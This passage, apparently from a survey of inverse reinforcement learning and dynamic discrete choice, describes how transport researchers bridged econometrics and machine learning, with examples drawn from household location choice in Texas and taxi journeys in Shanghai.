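Four of the first six works in the table deal with how real people move around. Transport researchers already knew from McFadden's and Wilson's work both ways of deriving the logit formula, so they could follow either DDC or IRL without learning a new subject.

Transport researchers' training also helped connect the two fields. Many of them work in civil engineering departments, and Angrist and colleagues list civil engineering among the branches of engineering that interact with economics. Yu, a civil engineering student at Berkeley, thanked a supervisor for supporting in-depth study of "many computer science courses", and also worked on a project about self-driving cars and intersections. This is one person's account of a direct route from travel behaviour to machine learning.

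Transport researchers also share both fields' goals. Yu wanted to know how households choose where to live, so that planners could anticipate the effects of new policies. The data covered around five million household histories in Texas between 2005 and 2011. Yu found that households preferred areas with a greater mix of land uses and better access to jobs, and that low-income households appeared to give less weight to the future. The second finding depends on the assumed form of the reward, because choices alone can't determine how much people value the future.

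Roads are also convenient for machine learning. Taxis produce long records of real decisions, and the outcomes of those decisions are certain, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate them. Rawat and Rust give this certainty as one reason why Zhao and Liang (2023) succeeded in applying adversarial IRL to taxi journeys in Shanghai. They add that Zhao and Liang aimed to match observed journeys, not to predict the effects of a policy.

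A shared subject was not enough to bring the literatures together. Ziebart and colleagues studied taxi drivers without citing any transport research. Mai and colleagues, who worked in transport and operations research, pointed out the red bus/blue bus problem in the Ziebart model only 11 years later, citing Kenneth Train's work in econometrics.

Transport researchers have since used an econometric model to interpret a machine-learning model. According to Rawat and Rust, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to predict people's activities and travel. Liang and colleagues then fitted a multinomial logit model to the network's predicted probabilities to find out which preferences it had learned.
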